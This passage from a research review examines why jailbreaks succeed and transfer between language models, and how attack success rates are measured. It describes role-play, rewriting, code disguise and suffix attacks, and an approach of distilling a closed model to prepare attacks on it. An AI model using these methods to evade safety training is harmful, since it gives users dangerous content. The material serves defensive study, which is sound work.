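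Recognition still had some influence when the forced opening was less committal. With that opening, one model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. When each refused request was paired with each answered one, the refused request had the higher harm score in 63% to 72% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is consistent with refusal competing with other tendencies.

The competing tendency seems to be ordinary text continuation. Kwon blocked the early part of a base model's answer from attending to the forced opening, which reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt left it at 64%. The base model had no trained refusal to suppress, so the opening's effect doesn't depend on a special mechanism for defeating safety training.

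### Linking recognition to refusal

Attacks that rewrite or encode the request produce a different pattern. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B: one used DAN-style characters, one had another model rewrite the request repeatedly, and one hid the request in program code. The table shows the pattern at a late layer.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal before the answer |
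|---|---|---|
| DAN-style character | High | Low |
| Rewriting by another model | Low | High |
| Disguise as code | Low | Low |

The first row agrees with the role-play results, and the other two suggest that the model misreads the request. However, the model complied with the rewritten prompts even though the refusal direction was active, so these two directions evidently don't explain every successful attack. The contrast was also weaker on Qwen2.5 7B, where characters and rewritten requests both left moderate to high signals of both kinds, and only the code disguise resembled harmless requests.

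The harmfulness signal returned once the models began to answer. Answers to the character and rewritten prompts resembled answers to openly harmful requests, as did answers to disguised code, though more weakly. This makes sense because a disguise changes the request, while the answer may state the harmful content openly. A model can therefore misread a request and still recognise harm in its own answer.

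Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the two directions together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities of the model's representations to the harmfulness and refusal directions, each at its own position, and let *m* be a target. For a harmful request, training reduces the penalty

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the target were 0.5, for example, a request with similarity scores of 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal would have a penalty of 0.4, because its refusal score is 0.4 below the target. For harmless requests, the penalty applies when either score is above zero. The same penalties apply to the opening of the answer. Further terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

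| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Disguise as code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |

The first four rows are attack success rates. Ordinary retraining on the same examples reduced the average success rate to 15.7% on Llama and 25.7% on Qwen, while the new method reduced it to 9.2% and 13.3%. Ordinary retraining also raised refusals of the harmless XSTest questions to 23.9% and 33.9%. The link between the directions therefore seems to help beyond what the examples alone achieve.

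These results don't prove that the original models recognised every request they now refuse, because the penalty also raises a harmfulness signal that is too low. The training can therefore improve recognition as well as link it to refusal. Linking the directions only in the prompt or only in the answer reduced attack success about as much on average as doing both, so it is unclear where the useful signal was. The small improvement against disguised code fits the idea that linking recognition to refusal can't help much when the model barely recognises the harm.

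The method also worked on Llama 3.1 70B, where the success rates of the first three attacks fell below 1% and the success rate of disguised code fell from 68.8% to 24.2%. Anyone with access to a model's weights could undo the protection by training the model on about 160 harmful examples. The researchers did not test attacks designed specifically to defeat the method.

### What jailbreak vectors share

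If some attacks cause misreading and others suppress refusal, one might expect a remedy for one type to fail against another. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found otherwise. For each type of jailbreak *j*, they averaged the change it made to the representation at the end of the prompt,

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(a_j(x)-a_0(x)\big),$$

where *D* is a set of harmful requests, $a_j(x)$ is the representation of request *x* with the jailbreak and $a_0(x)$ the one without it. The result is a jailbreak vector. The vectors for most types had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, although the attacks ranged from fictional characters and style rules to suffixes.

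The researchers then subtracted each vector while four older open models processed jailbreaks that had succeeded before, mostly of types other than the one the vector came from. Overall, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on any model, whichever vector was subtracted, and for most vectors the figure was below 5%. When a random vector of the same size was subtracted, 57% to 71% still worked. Even the vector from suffix attacks blocked attacks written in ordinary language. Adding a jailbreak vector to plain harmful requests also produced harmful answers far more often than adding a random one.

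Ball and colleagues suspected that the shared component was a weaker perception of harm. Most jailbreaks did make the model's representations less similar to a harmfulness direction, but the size of this reduction did not predict success well. One jailbreak using a villainous character succeeded on 96.9% of requests to a Qwen model with a fairly small reduction. Ball and colleagues also took their main measurements at a formatting token, where Zhao and colleagues found that representations reflect refusal more than harmfulness. When Ball and colleagues averaged over the whole request instead, the reductions were smaller on three of the four models.

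The shared component may therefore be mostly a weaker refusal signal. A model's refusal signal could be weak before it answers either because the model misread the request or because the attack overrode its refusal. A vector that restores refusal could then block both kinds of attack, so blocking an attack this way would not show which kind it was.

### Doubts about measuring recognition

All these results assume that the scores reflect harm and not just familiar wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on simple classifiers trained to detect harmful requests from a model's representations. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the training datasets, but many failed on other datasets. One that used the representations of Llama 3.1 70B was 99.4% accurate on held-out examples but detected only 0.5% of the harmful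 requests in HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues then made harmful requests harmless by changing the key words and keeping the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers labelled at least 63% of the harmless versions as malicious. When they also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The classifiers had apparently learned how people tend to phrase harmful requests in those datasets.

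This is a good reason not to call a classifier's score a belief without further evidence. The reply-inversion test provides some, because changing the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers when it was asked about harm. Kwon's classifier also gave harmful requests the same score with and without obvious trigger words, but its score averaged only 0.49 on unsafe questions from XSTest. These measures probably capture something about harm, but also the style of the examples used to build them.

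A low score can also be misleading. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that classifiers reading only the final token missed many jailbreaks, although signs of harm were detectable earlier in the prompt. Taking the highest score from any token produced too many false alarms, but a method that tracked how the representations changed over the prompt caught many of the missed attacks. Some prompts that seem misread when judged by the final token may therefore have contained a recognisable sign of harm earlier.

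### Which explanation fits which attack

The override explanation, in which the model recognises a disguised request but complies anyway, best fits forced openings, because they don't affect recognition and work through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text. It also fits most role-play attacks, though Qwen2's results on templates show that a character or scene can sometimes weaken recognition too. Suffixes mostly suppress refusal, but their text is optimised to produce an effect, so this is weak evidence about whether instructions in ordinary language compete with refusal.

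Misreading explains persuasion and rewriting better, at least in part. An innocent reason may make the model represent a request as harmless, which supports the view that context changes meaning. It may also give a human reader grounds to doubt that the sender means harm. Misreading best explains the success of requests disguised in code, but the cause could be either the surrounding code or a lack of such examples in safety training. Among context attacks, gradual escalation also seems to involve misreading, because the earlier conversation made harmful answers look harmless to a classifier. The success of requests in verse or the past tense is harder to explain, because none of these studies measured harmfulness separately from refusal for such requests.

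Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The tests on models with around 70 billion mainly show that the linking method still works and that classifiers still fail on new data. Outside researchers cannot make the same measurements on leading commercial models, many of which reason in writing before they answer.

A model may recognise a harmful request at first and then reason its way to a misreading. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes open reasoning models that became more compliant after training on harmless subjects such as mathematics. While working through harmful requests, they sometimes supplied an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned, and an internal measure of harmfulness was lower when they did. A small amount of training in reasoning about safety largely prevented this.

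## Why the same attack works on different models

A customer who gets one bookshop's assistant to reveal the ending of the novel can try the same prompt on a rival shop's assistant. If it works there too, the attack has transferred from the source model to the target. Transfer worries security researchers because an attacker can develop a prompt on a freely available model, where no company is watching, and then use it on a commercial one.

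It is also puzzling that some attacks transfer between models and others don't. Past-tense questions and poems worked on chat models from several companies, but Emelin and colleagues found that most word-sense attacks failed to transfer even between two translation systems that differed only in their random starting point.

The same attack may work on different models because they represent text in similar ways, so a prompt that makes one model represent a harmful request as harmless has much the same effect on another. Another possible explanation is that models learn from much the same text and so respond alike to the same words, even if their internal workings differ. Developers may also train their models on similar examples of refusal, leaving similar gaps in what the models refuse.

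These explanations lead to different predictions. If transfer depends on shared representations, attacks should transfer best between models that represent text most similarly. If similar behaviour is enough, attacks written in natural language should transfer even between models whose internals differ. If shared gaps are the cause, two models with the same pretraining but different safety training should be vulnerable to different attacks.

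### A measure of similarity between models

Researchers can't compare two models' representations number by number. A small Llama model uses 2,048 numbers per token and a large one uses 8,192. Even when the counts match, the tenth number in one model has no particular connection with the tenth number in another.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, avoided this problem by comparing neighbours. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded one representation per prompt, at the last token before the answer and about four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. If $G_A$ is the set of all links from a prompt to its neighbours in model *A*, and $G_B$ the same for model *B*, the similarity of the two models is

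$$\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|},$$

the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one.

Suppose there are four prompts, each with one neighbour. Model *A* groups prompts by the kind of text they ask for, while model *B* groups them more by subject.

| Prompt | Nearest in model *A* | Nearest in model *B* | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for bread | Recipe for cake | Poem about bread | No |
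| Recipe for cake | Recipe for bread | Recipe for bread | Yes |
| Poem about bread | Poem about the sea | Recipe for bread | No |
| Poem about the sea | Poem about bread | Poem about bread | Yes |

The models share two links. Together they have six different ones, so their similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33.

With 100 neighbours per prompt, a similarity of 0.28 means two models share about 44 of the 100 on average. Two random lists would share only about one. Scores above 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbours, were rare among the models Angell and colleagues compared.

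The researchers used harmless prompts so that similarities in how the models refuse couldn't raise the score. But they chose the depth that best predicted transfer, so the measure probably looks slightly more useful than it would on new models.

### Similarity and transfer in 20 models

The team tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. All had some safety training. The team attacked them with an existing collection of 10,329 prompts, which applies 33 strategies to each of 313 harmful requests. The strategies include fictional characters, persuasion, ciphers and suffixes.

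Each model answered every prompt ten times, for a total of more than two million answers. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. The strength of an attack on a model is the average of the ten scores, and the attack succeeds if the highest score is at least 0.5. For example, a prompt with three answers scored 0.9 and seven scored 0 has a strength of 0.27 but counts as a success.

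Collecting several answers to each prompt is important when measuring transfer, because models often respond differently to the same prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. If each model answered only once, many attacks would seem to fail on the target just by chance.

The researchers then used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. Twenty models give 380 ordered pairs of source and target, and the researchers averaged the two directions for each pair of models.

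No pair with highly similar representations had a low AUROC. Among pairs with less similar representations, AUROC varied a lot and was sometimes high too. In a seminar, Angell (2026) described the overall relationship as a loose correlation. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. According to the paper, this suggests that the link strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are closely related Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

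The AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. If only 50 of the 10,329 prompts succeed against a well-protected target, and those 50 are also the strongest on the source, the AUROC is close to 1. Some prompts are also bad attacks on any model, for example because the disguise makes the request unreadable, and this raises the AUROC of every pair. The useful evidence is therefore the difference in AUROC between similar and dissimilar pairs of models.

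That difference still has more than one possible cause. Models from the same family had the most similar representations, but they often share training data too, and their developer probably gave them similar safety training. Any of these similarities would help attacks transfer within a family.

### Training one model to imitate another

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity between models causes attacks to transfer by making some models more similar. They used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. They also mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its ability to refuse. They report that students trained without these refusals lost their safety training.

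Distillation made models from different families more similar in all three pairs tested. Distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen 2.5 14B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of 100. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Distillation between models of the same family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because such models have already learned from the same data or from each other.

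Transfer also improved. For each student, the researchers selected the prompts that were strong against it and averaged their success scores on the teacher. This average rose during distillation in all three pairs. Neither the teacher nor the collection of prompts changed, so each prompt remained as effective against the teacher as before. The average rose because distillation changed which prompts were strong against the student.

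An invented example shows how that can raise the average. Suppose 100 prompts are strong against the student and 30 of them also work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 30%. If the student then learns to resist 40 of the 70 prompts that the teacher resists, 60 strong prompts remain. The same 30 still work on the teacher, so the transfer rate rises to 50%.

A well-known role-play prompt called AIM, which assigns the model an amoral character, was very effective against Qwen 2.5 7B, with an average strength of almost 0.9, but not against Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it mostly refused the prompt, so it became more like Llama in what it resisted. An attacker would gain only a better way of choosing prompts from this result.

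A second experiment is more convincing. The team optimised new suffixes against each student before and after distillation. Strong suffixes from the distilled students worked more often on the teachers than those from the undistilled students, in all three pairs and at every threshold for strength. The gain was small for the smallest student, but Angell put it at almost 50% for a larger one and more for the largest. An attacker could therefore ask a closed model only harmless questions, train an open model on the answers, and use the open model to prepare attacks on the closed one.

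This is good evidence that making models more alike helps attacks transfer, though it comes from only three pairs and one kind of attack. It doesn't show that the representations are responsible, because distillation trains the student to produce the same answers as the teacher and changes the student's representations in the process. The experiment therefore made both behaviour and representations more similar. The researchers also measured similarity with prompts from the collection the students had trained on, so some of the increase may be specific to those prompts.

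### Two networks with the same output

In theory, it is easy to separate behaviour from representations, because simple networks can compute the same function in different internal coordinates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a 2026 paper on why some attacks transfer and others don't, considers such networks and concludes that attacks on the input transfer readily, while attacks on the representations transfer only if the coordinates match.

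The simplest case has a network that turns an input into a representation *h* and calculates its output as the dot product $w\cdot h$, where *w* is a list of weights. A second network does the same but rotates everything by *R*, so its representation is *Rh* and its weights are *Rw*. Rotation preserves dot products, so

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w\cdot h.$$

The two networks give the same output for every possible input. Any attack that changes the input to make the first network err therefore transfers to the second, which makes the same mistake.

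Now suppose the attacker can reach inside the first network and add a list of numbers *v* to its representation. The output changes by $w\cdot v$. For a given length ε, the most effective *v* points in the same direction as *w* and changes the output by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. Adding the same *v* inside the second network changes its output by

$$(Rw)\cdot v = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta,$$

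where θ is the angle between *w* and *Rw*. The attack keeps a share cos θ of its effect.

Suppose one network has the representation (3, 1) and outputs the first number, 3. A second network has the same representation rotated by a quarter turn, (−1, 3), and outputs the second number, also 3. Adding 2 to the first number in each representation raises the first network's output to 5, but it changes the second network's representation to (1, 3) and leaves its output at 3.

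With more dimensions, a random rotation almost always has nearly this effect, because two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles. In *d* dimensions, the average size of cos θ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

The 8-billion-parameter Llama models use *d* = 4,096 numbers per token, for which the formula gives 0.012. An attack on the representation would therefore keep only about 1% of its effect on average, and half the time it would push the output the wrong way.

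Real models differ by more than a rotation, but experiments agree with the general idea. Some models also accept images, which they convert into representations through a component called a projector. Each model learns its own projector, so an altered image acts on one model's internal coordinates much as *v* does. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports that text jailbreaks transfer between such models but image jailbreaks do not. The models are of the same kind in both cases, and only the route of the attack differs. Work listed by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, found that image jailbreaks transferred partially, and only between models with almost identical training or between different stages of one model's training.

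An attack written as text can be given to any model unchanged. Model families split text into tokens differently, but they all receive the same words and have learned their meanings from similar sources.

### Similar but rotated

This result is compatible with that of Angell and colleagues because "similar" means something different in each. They found that attacks transfer better between models with similar representations, while the rotation argument shows that an attack on text can transfer perfectly between networks whose representations look completely different.

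A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so every prompt keeps the same nearest neighbours. The two networks in the derivation would therefore have a similarity of 1 by the neighbour measure, the highest possible score. But an attack on the representations of one has almost no effect on the other, because the two networks use different coordinates.

Something similar seems to be true of language models. Thirteen versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which differ only in their further training, produced representations of the same text with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. Attacks that insert optimised numbers in place of word embeddings transferred well between them. Between models from different developers, the cosine similarity was below 0.05, and these attacks failed. But some of these pairs scored as high as 0.99 out of 1 on a similarity measure that ignores rotation.

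This makes the first two explanations more similar. A text attack can transfer between models whose coordinates don't match. The neighbour measure shows whether two models represent the same prompts as similar, and models that do will probably also respond similarly. Similar representations in this sense may cause transfer or may only be a sign that two models compute similar functions, and no experiment so far has distinguished these possibilities.

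### Attacks that lose their effect

Many attacks fail to transfer even though models respond so similarly. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* by measuring how much each part of a prompt affects a model's reading of the sender's intent. They added the unfinished sentence "This intent is" after the prompt and recorded the model's scores for the next word. They then deleted each word of the prompt in turn and measured how much the scores changed. TextFooler ranks words in a similar way, but by their effect on a label instead of on the model's view of intent.

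In the main example, a harmful five-word request, a Llama 2 model without safety training gave every word about the same importance. In both the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter chat versions, the two words that made the request harmful accounted for 58% of the total importance, though the split between those two words differed.

The researchers then attacked the smaller chat model in two ways. One attack added a suffix to the request, and the other used another model to rewrite the request and surround it with a framing text. They measured how important the added text was on both models.

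| Added text | Importance on the source (7B) | Importance on the target (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 63% | 35% |
| Framing text | 67% | 43% |

The added text drew importance away from the harmful words on the source model, but did this much less well on the target, where the harmful words regained part of their influence. Lin and colleagues conclude that the attacks had become too closely fitted to the source. As evidence, they report that swapping the two halves of the suffix lowered its importance on the source from 63% to 40%. Swapping the text before the rewritten request with the text after it lowered the importance of the framing from 67% to 49%.

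The percentages come from a single request, and a word that affects how the model describes intent doesn't necessarily affect whether it refuses. But across the requests in AdvBench, the importance of words also changed more between the source and target models for suffixes than for rewritten prompts.

The table shows how often attacks developed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model worked on other models. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase, which is a lenient standard. Another model assigned the harm score, which runs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

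| Target | Suffix, success | Suffix, harm score | Rewritten, success | Rewritten, harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% | 1.05 | 56.2% | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 1.05 | 67.3% | 2.42 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 3.23 | 79.6% | 1.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% | 3.24 | 81.8% | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 1.80 | 85.6% | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 1.53 | 72.1% | 1.77 |

The suffixes nearly always worked on Vicuna and Mistral but almost never on the larger Llama 2 model, which is the model in the table most closely related to the source. Similarity alone can't explain this. Vicuna and Mistral are easier to attack, and Vicuna even answers some harmful requests without any suffix, so part of its 92.3% success rate may not be due to the attack. A fair measure of transfer would subtract the success rate of the plain request, which the table doesn't include.

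Rewritten prompts gave more even results, with success rates from 56.2% to 85.6%. They use ordinary language, which every chat model has learned to follow. However, their harm scores were low, meaning many answers contained neither a refusal phrase nor much harmful content.

Suffixes probably transfer less evenly because almost no training text looks like an optimised suffix. Training on similar text makes models respond similarly to sentences that people write, but each model's response to a suffix depends largely on chance differences in its weights. Angell and colleagues call transfer inconsistent, especially to models with heavy safety training, and cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* by Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024).

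### Which suffixes transfer

Some suffixes also work on requests or models other than those they were made for. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties these suffixes share. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of two small models (100 for each of 100 harmful requests) and used one suffix per request for two larger models. Most of their analysis concerns suffixes reused on other requests to the same model, but they also tested transfer between the two small models.

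They measured three quantities with the refusal direction *r*. One is how strongly the plain request activates it. Another is the push, the amount by which the suffix reduces that activation. If $a$ is the representation of the plain request and $a_s$ the representation with the suffix, then

$$\text{push} = \langle a, r\rangle - \langle a_s, r\rangle.$$

For example, if the activation drops from 8 to 3, the push is 5. The remaining quantity is the size of the change at right angles to the refusal direction.

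The table shows the effect of each quantity considered alone. Each figure is the factor by which the odds of success are multiplied when that quantity rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal of the plain request | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Push away from refusal | 3.4 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
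| Change in other directions | 2.6 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 1.3 |

On three of the models, suffixes with a larger push succeeded much more often. Vicuna was the exception, perhaps because it refuses less reliably to begin with. Even there, a larger push helped once the analysis included all three quantities. Changes in other directions also mattered on every model, so successful suffixes do more than reduce the refusal signal. Similarity in meaning between two requests barely predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

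The team also had a model reword each request in ten ways. Wordings with a weaker refusal signal were only slightly easier to attack, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

Of the two small models, Llama 3.2 refused more reliably, and suffixes made on it worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. For transfer from Llama to Qwen, all three quantities predicted success much as they did within Qwen. There were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to find a pattern.

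Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why an attack transfers better in one direction than the other, but the strength of the target's refusal can. A suffix that overcomes a strong tendency to refuse will often overcome a weaker one, while a suffix that barely overcomes a weak tendency will fail against a strong one. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer, which hides such effects.

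### Role-play and ciphers

In the final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), Angell and colleagues added a comparison of attack types and found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. They take this to mean that natural-language attacks exploit what models have in common, while ciphers rely on peculiarities of individual models.

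In the seminar, Angell used "persona" to mean more than role-play. It covered prompts that appeal to the model's helpfulness, including those that cite an authority or claim an educational purpose. The comparison is therefore between attacks in ordinary language and attacks that encode the request.

The result agrees with the transfer tests by Xu and colleagues, in which a context attack carried over much better than a cipher attack. But the gap may only reflect whether the target can decode the request. Angell describes a model that received a request without its vowels, partly misunderstood it and gave harmless advice about remote access to a computer. That attack failed because the model couldn't read the request, not because its safety training was better or its representations were subtly different. If decoding explains the gap, some ciphers should transfer better to more capable models,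 just as Base64 worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Comparing only models that can decode the cipher would show how much of the gap remains.

Some attacks in ordinary language also fail to transfer. AIM was one of the most successful prompts in the collection, yet Angell said it worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and, as far as Angell recalled, the Gemma 2 models. The other models can surely understand a story about an amoral character, so perhaps their developers had trained them on this widely circulated prompt or on similar ones.

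Angell also doubted that all types of attack transfer for the same reason. Suffixes interfere with the refusal direction, but it is unclear whether the most successful persona attacks do too.

### Testing the shared-gap explanation

Results like those for AIM show that safety training affects which attacks transfer. At the seminar, an audience member suggested that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but would answer harmful requests before the training that it refuses afterwards. Angell accepted that such a counterexample is possible. The 20 models don't include one because all of them had received safety training.

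The reply was that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so any correlation found with them is more impressive. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't answer the counterexample that two models can be highly similar by the neighbour measure and still differ completely in what they refuse.

The distillation experiment is evidence that shared gaps don't fully explain why attacks transfer. The students never saw how their teachers respond to harmful requests, so they can't have learned the teachers' gaps directly from examples of refusal. Yet suffixes made on the students transferred better. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in the representations, not merely a failure of safety training to generalise.

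That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The student that came to resist AIM had also seen only harmless answers from its teacher, so harmless answers can evidently pass on some effects of safety training. If a student can acquire its teacher's resistance this way, it may also acquire its teacher's gaps. Someone at the seminar suggested that further training of any kind might instead have made the student more resistant. Training the same student on harmless answers from a teacher that gives in to AIM would help decide between the two explanations.

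The explanations can also combine. Similar training data explains why nearly all models from different companies can read a poem or a question about the past, and why they tend to recover the same request from it. Whether they then comply depends on the company. In the poetry study by Bisconti and colleagues, verse raised the attack success rate for every company's models, but by very different amounts.

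Researchers could measure these influences separately by giving copies of one pretrained model different safety training. The training examples for one copy could leave out past-tense questions, and those for another could leave out fictional characters. If the copies failed on different attacks, shared gaps in safety training would explain much of the transfer between commercial models. If they failed on the same attacks, the cause would have to be something the copies learned before safety training.

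## How far reported success rates measure real harm

Two teams can test the same attack on the same model and report very different success rates because they chose different requests, counted different numbers of attempts or used different judges. Even an undisputed success may do little harm, because a model can agree to a request and still give a useless answer.

### Easy requests and repeated attempts

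Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a large comparison of jailbreaks that used 160 supposedly harmful requests. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded without any jailbreak, and in some categories the figure reached 94%. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, there was only one that a model would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules by answering. High success rates on such requests are weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

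The number of attempts can matter even more. If a prompt works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* tries works is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

A prompt that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
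| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The last column matches a published comparison. The paper reported that changing the settings that control how a Llama 2 model randomly picks words succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a suffix attack. But it used the most harmful-looking of 392 responses for its own method and only one response for the suffix attack.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings. The success rate over 49 tries rose as randomness increased, because more requests then had at least a small chance of success. In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, if 20 always succeed and the others never do, the success rate is 20% however often the attacker tries. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the rate after ten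 tries is 89%.

The researchers also sent the 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with sampling randomness set high, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries, and most stayed below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent effect of those jailbreaks may have come from retrying.

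Real attackers can retry, so counting the best of many responses is fair if the plain request gets as many tries. Retrying helps some attacks more than others. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts per attack for each of twelve questions. An attack that rewrites the request and hides it in a harmless-looking task sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on every question. An attack that optimises its prompt against the model's word probabilities had the same result all ten times on eleven of the twelve questions, so retrying it would rarely help.

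### StrongREJECT

Many early studies counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argued that this method greatly exaggerated what attackers obtained. One study had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce that result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the full answers to a request about explosives contained nothing an attacker could act on.

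Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, contains 313 requests that leading models refused when asked directly. A judge model decides whether each response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing would score (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no useful content.

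To test the judge, five people rated 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks, and the researchers took the median rating for each response. The table compares these ratings with those of several automated judges. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo correlates with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order.

| Judge | Average overstatement | Average error | Ranking of attacks |
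|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Model asked whether the response is a refusal | 0.35 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The judges that checked only for refusals tended to rank less useful attacks above more useful ones. StrongREJECT had some advantage in this test because it was designed to measure how useful a response would be to an attacker, which is also what the human ratings measured.

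Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on three models. On GPT-4o, only two averaged above 0.5, and most scored below 0.2. The most effective jailbreaks used another model to rewrite the request or argue for it. Yet an attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged 0.95, so low scores for individual jailbreaks didn't mean the model was safe.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, which would explain why so many answers scored badly even when the model did not refuse. They tested this in two settings where refusal plays no part. They sent the jailbroken requests to a model retrained not to refuse, and they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

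### How far judges disagree

Even with better judges, there is no settled definition of a successful jailbreak. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, collected 330 of GPT-4o mini's responses to jailbreaks, leaving out those with refusal phrases. They counted a response as a success only if it showed an understanding of the original request and answered it completely, and 73 met this standard. They then ran judges from earlier studies on the same responses, mostly with GPT-4o mini as the judging model. The success rates in the last column are calculated from each judge's published error rates.

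| Judge | Real successes found | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100% | 22% |
| JailbreakRadar | 98.6% | 92% |
| Judge from the past-tense study | 75.3% | 42% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84.9% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | 25.7% | 8% |

The same responses could therefore give a success rate of 8% or 92%. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since JailbreakRadar also counts partial answers and expressions of willingness as successes.

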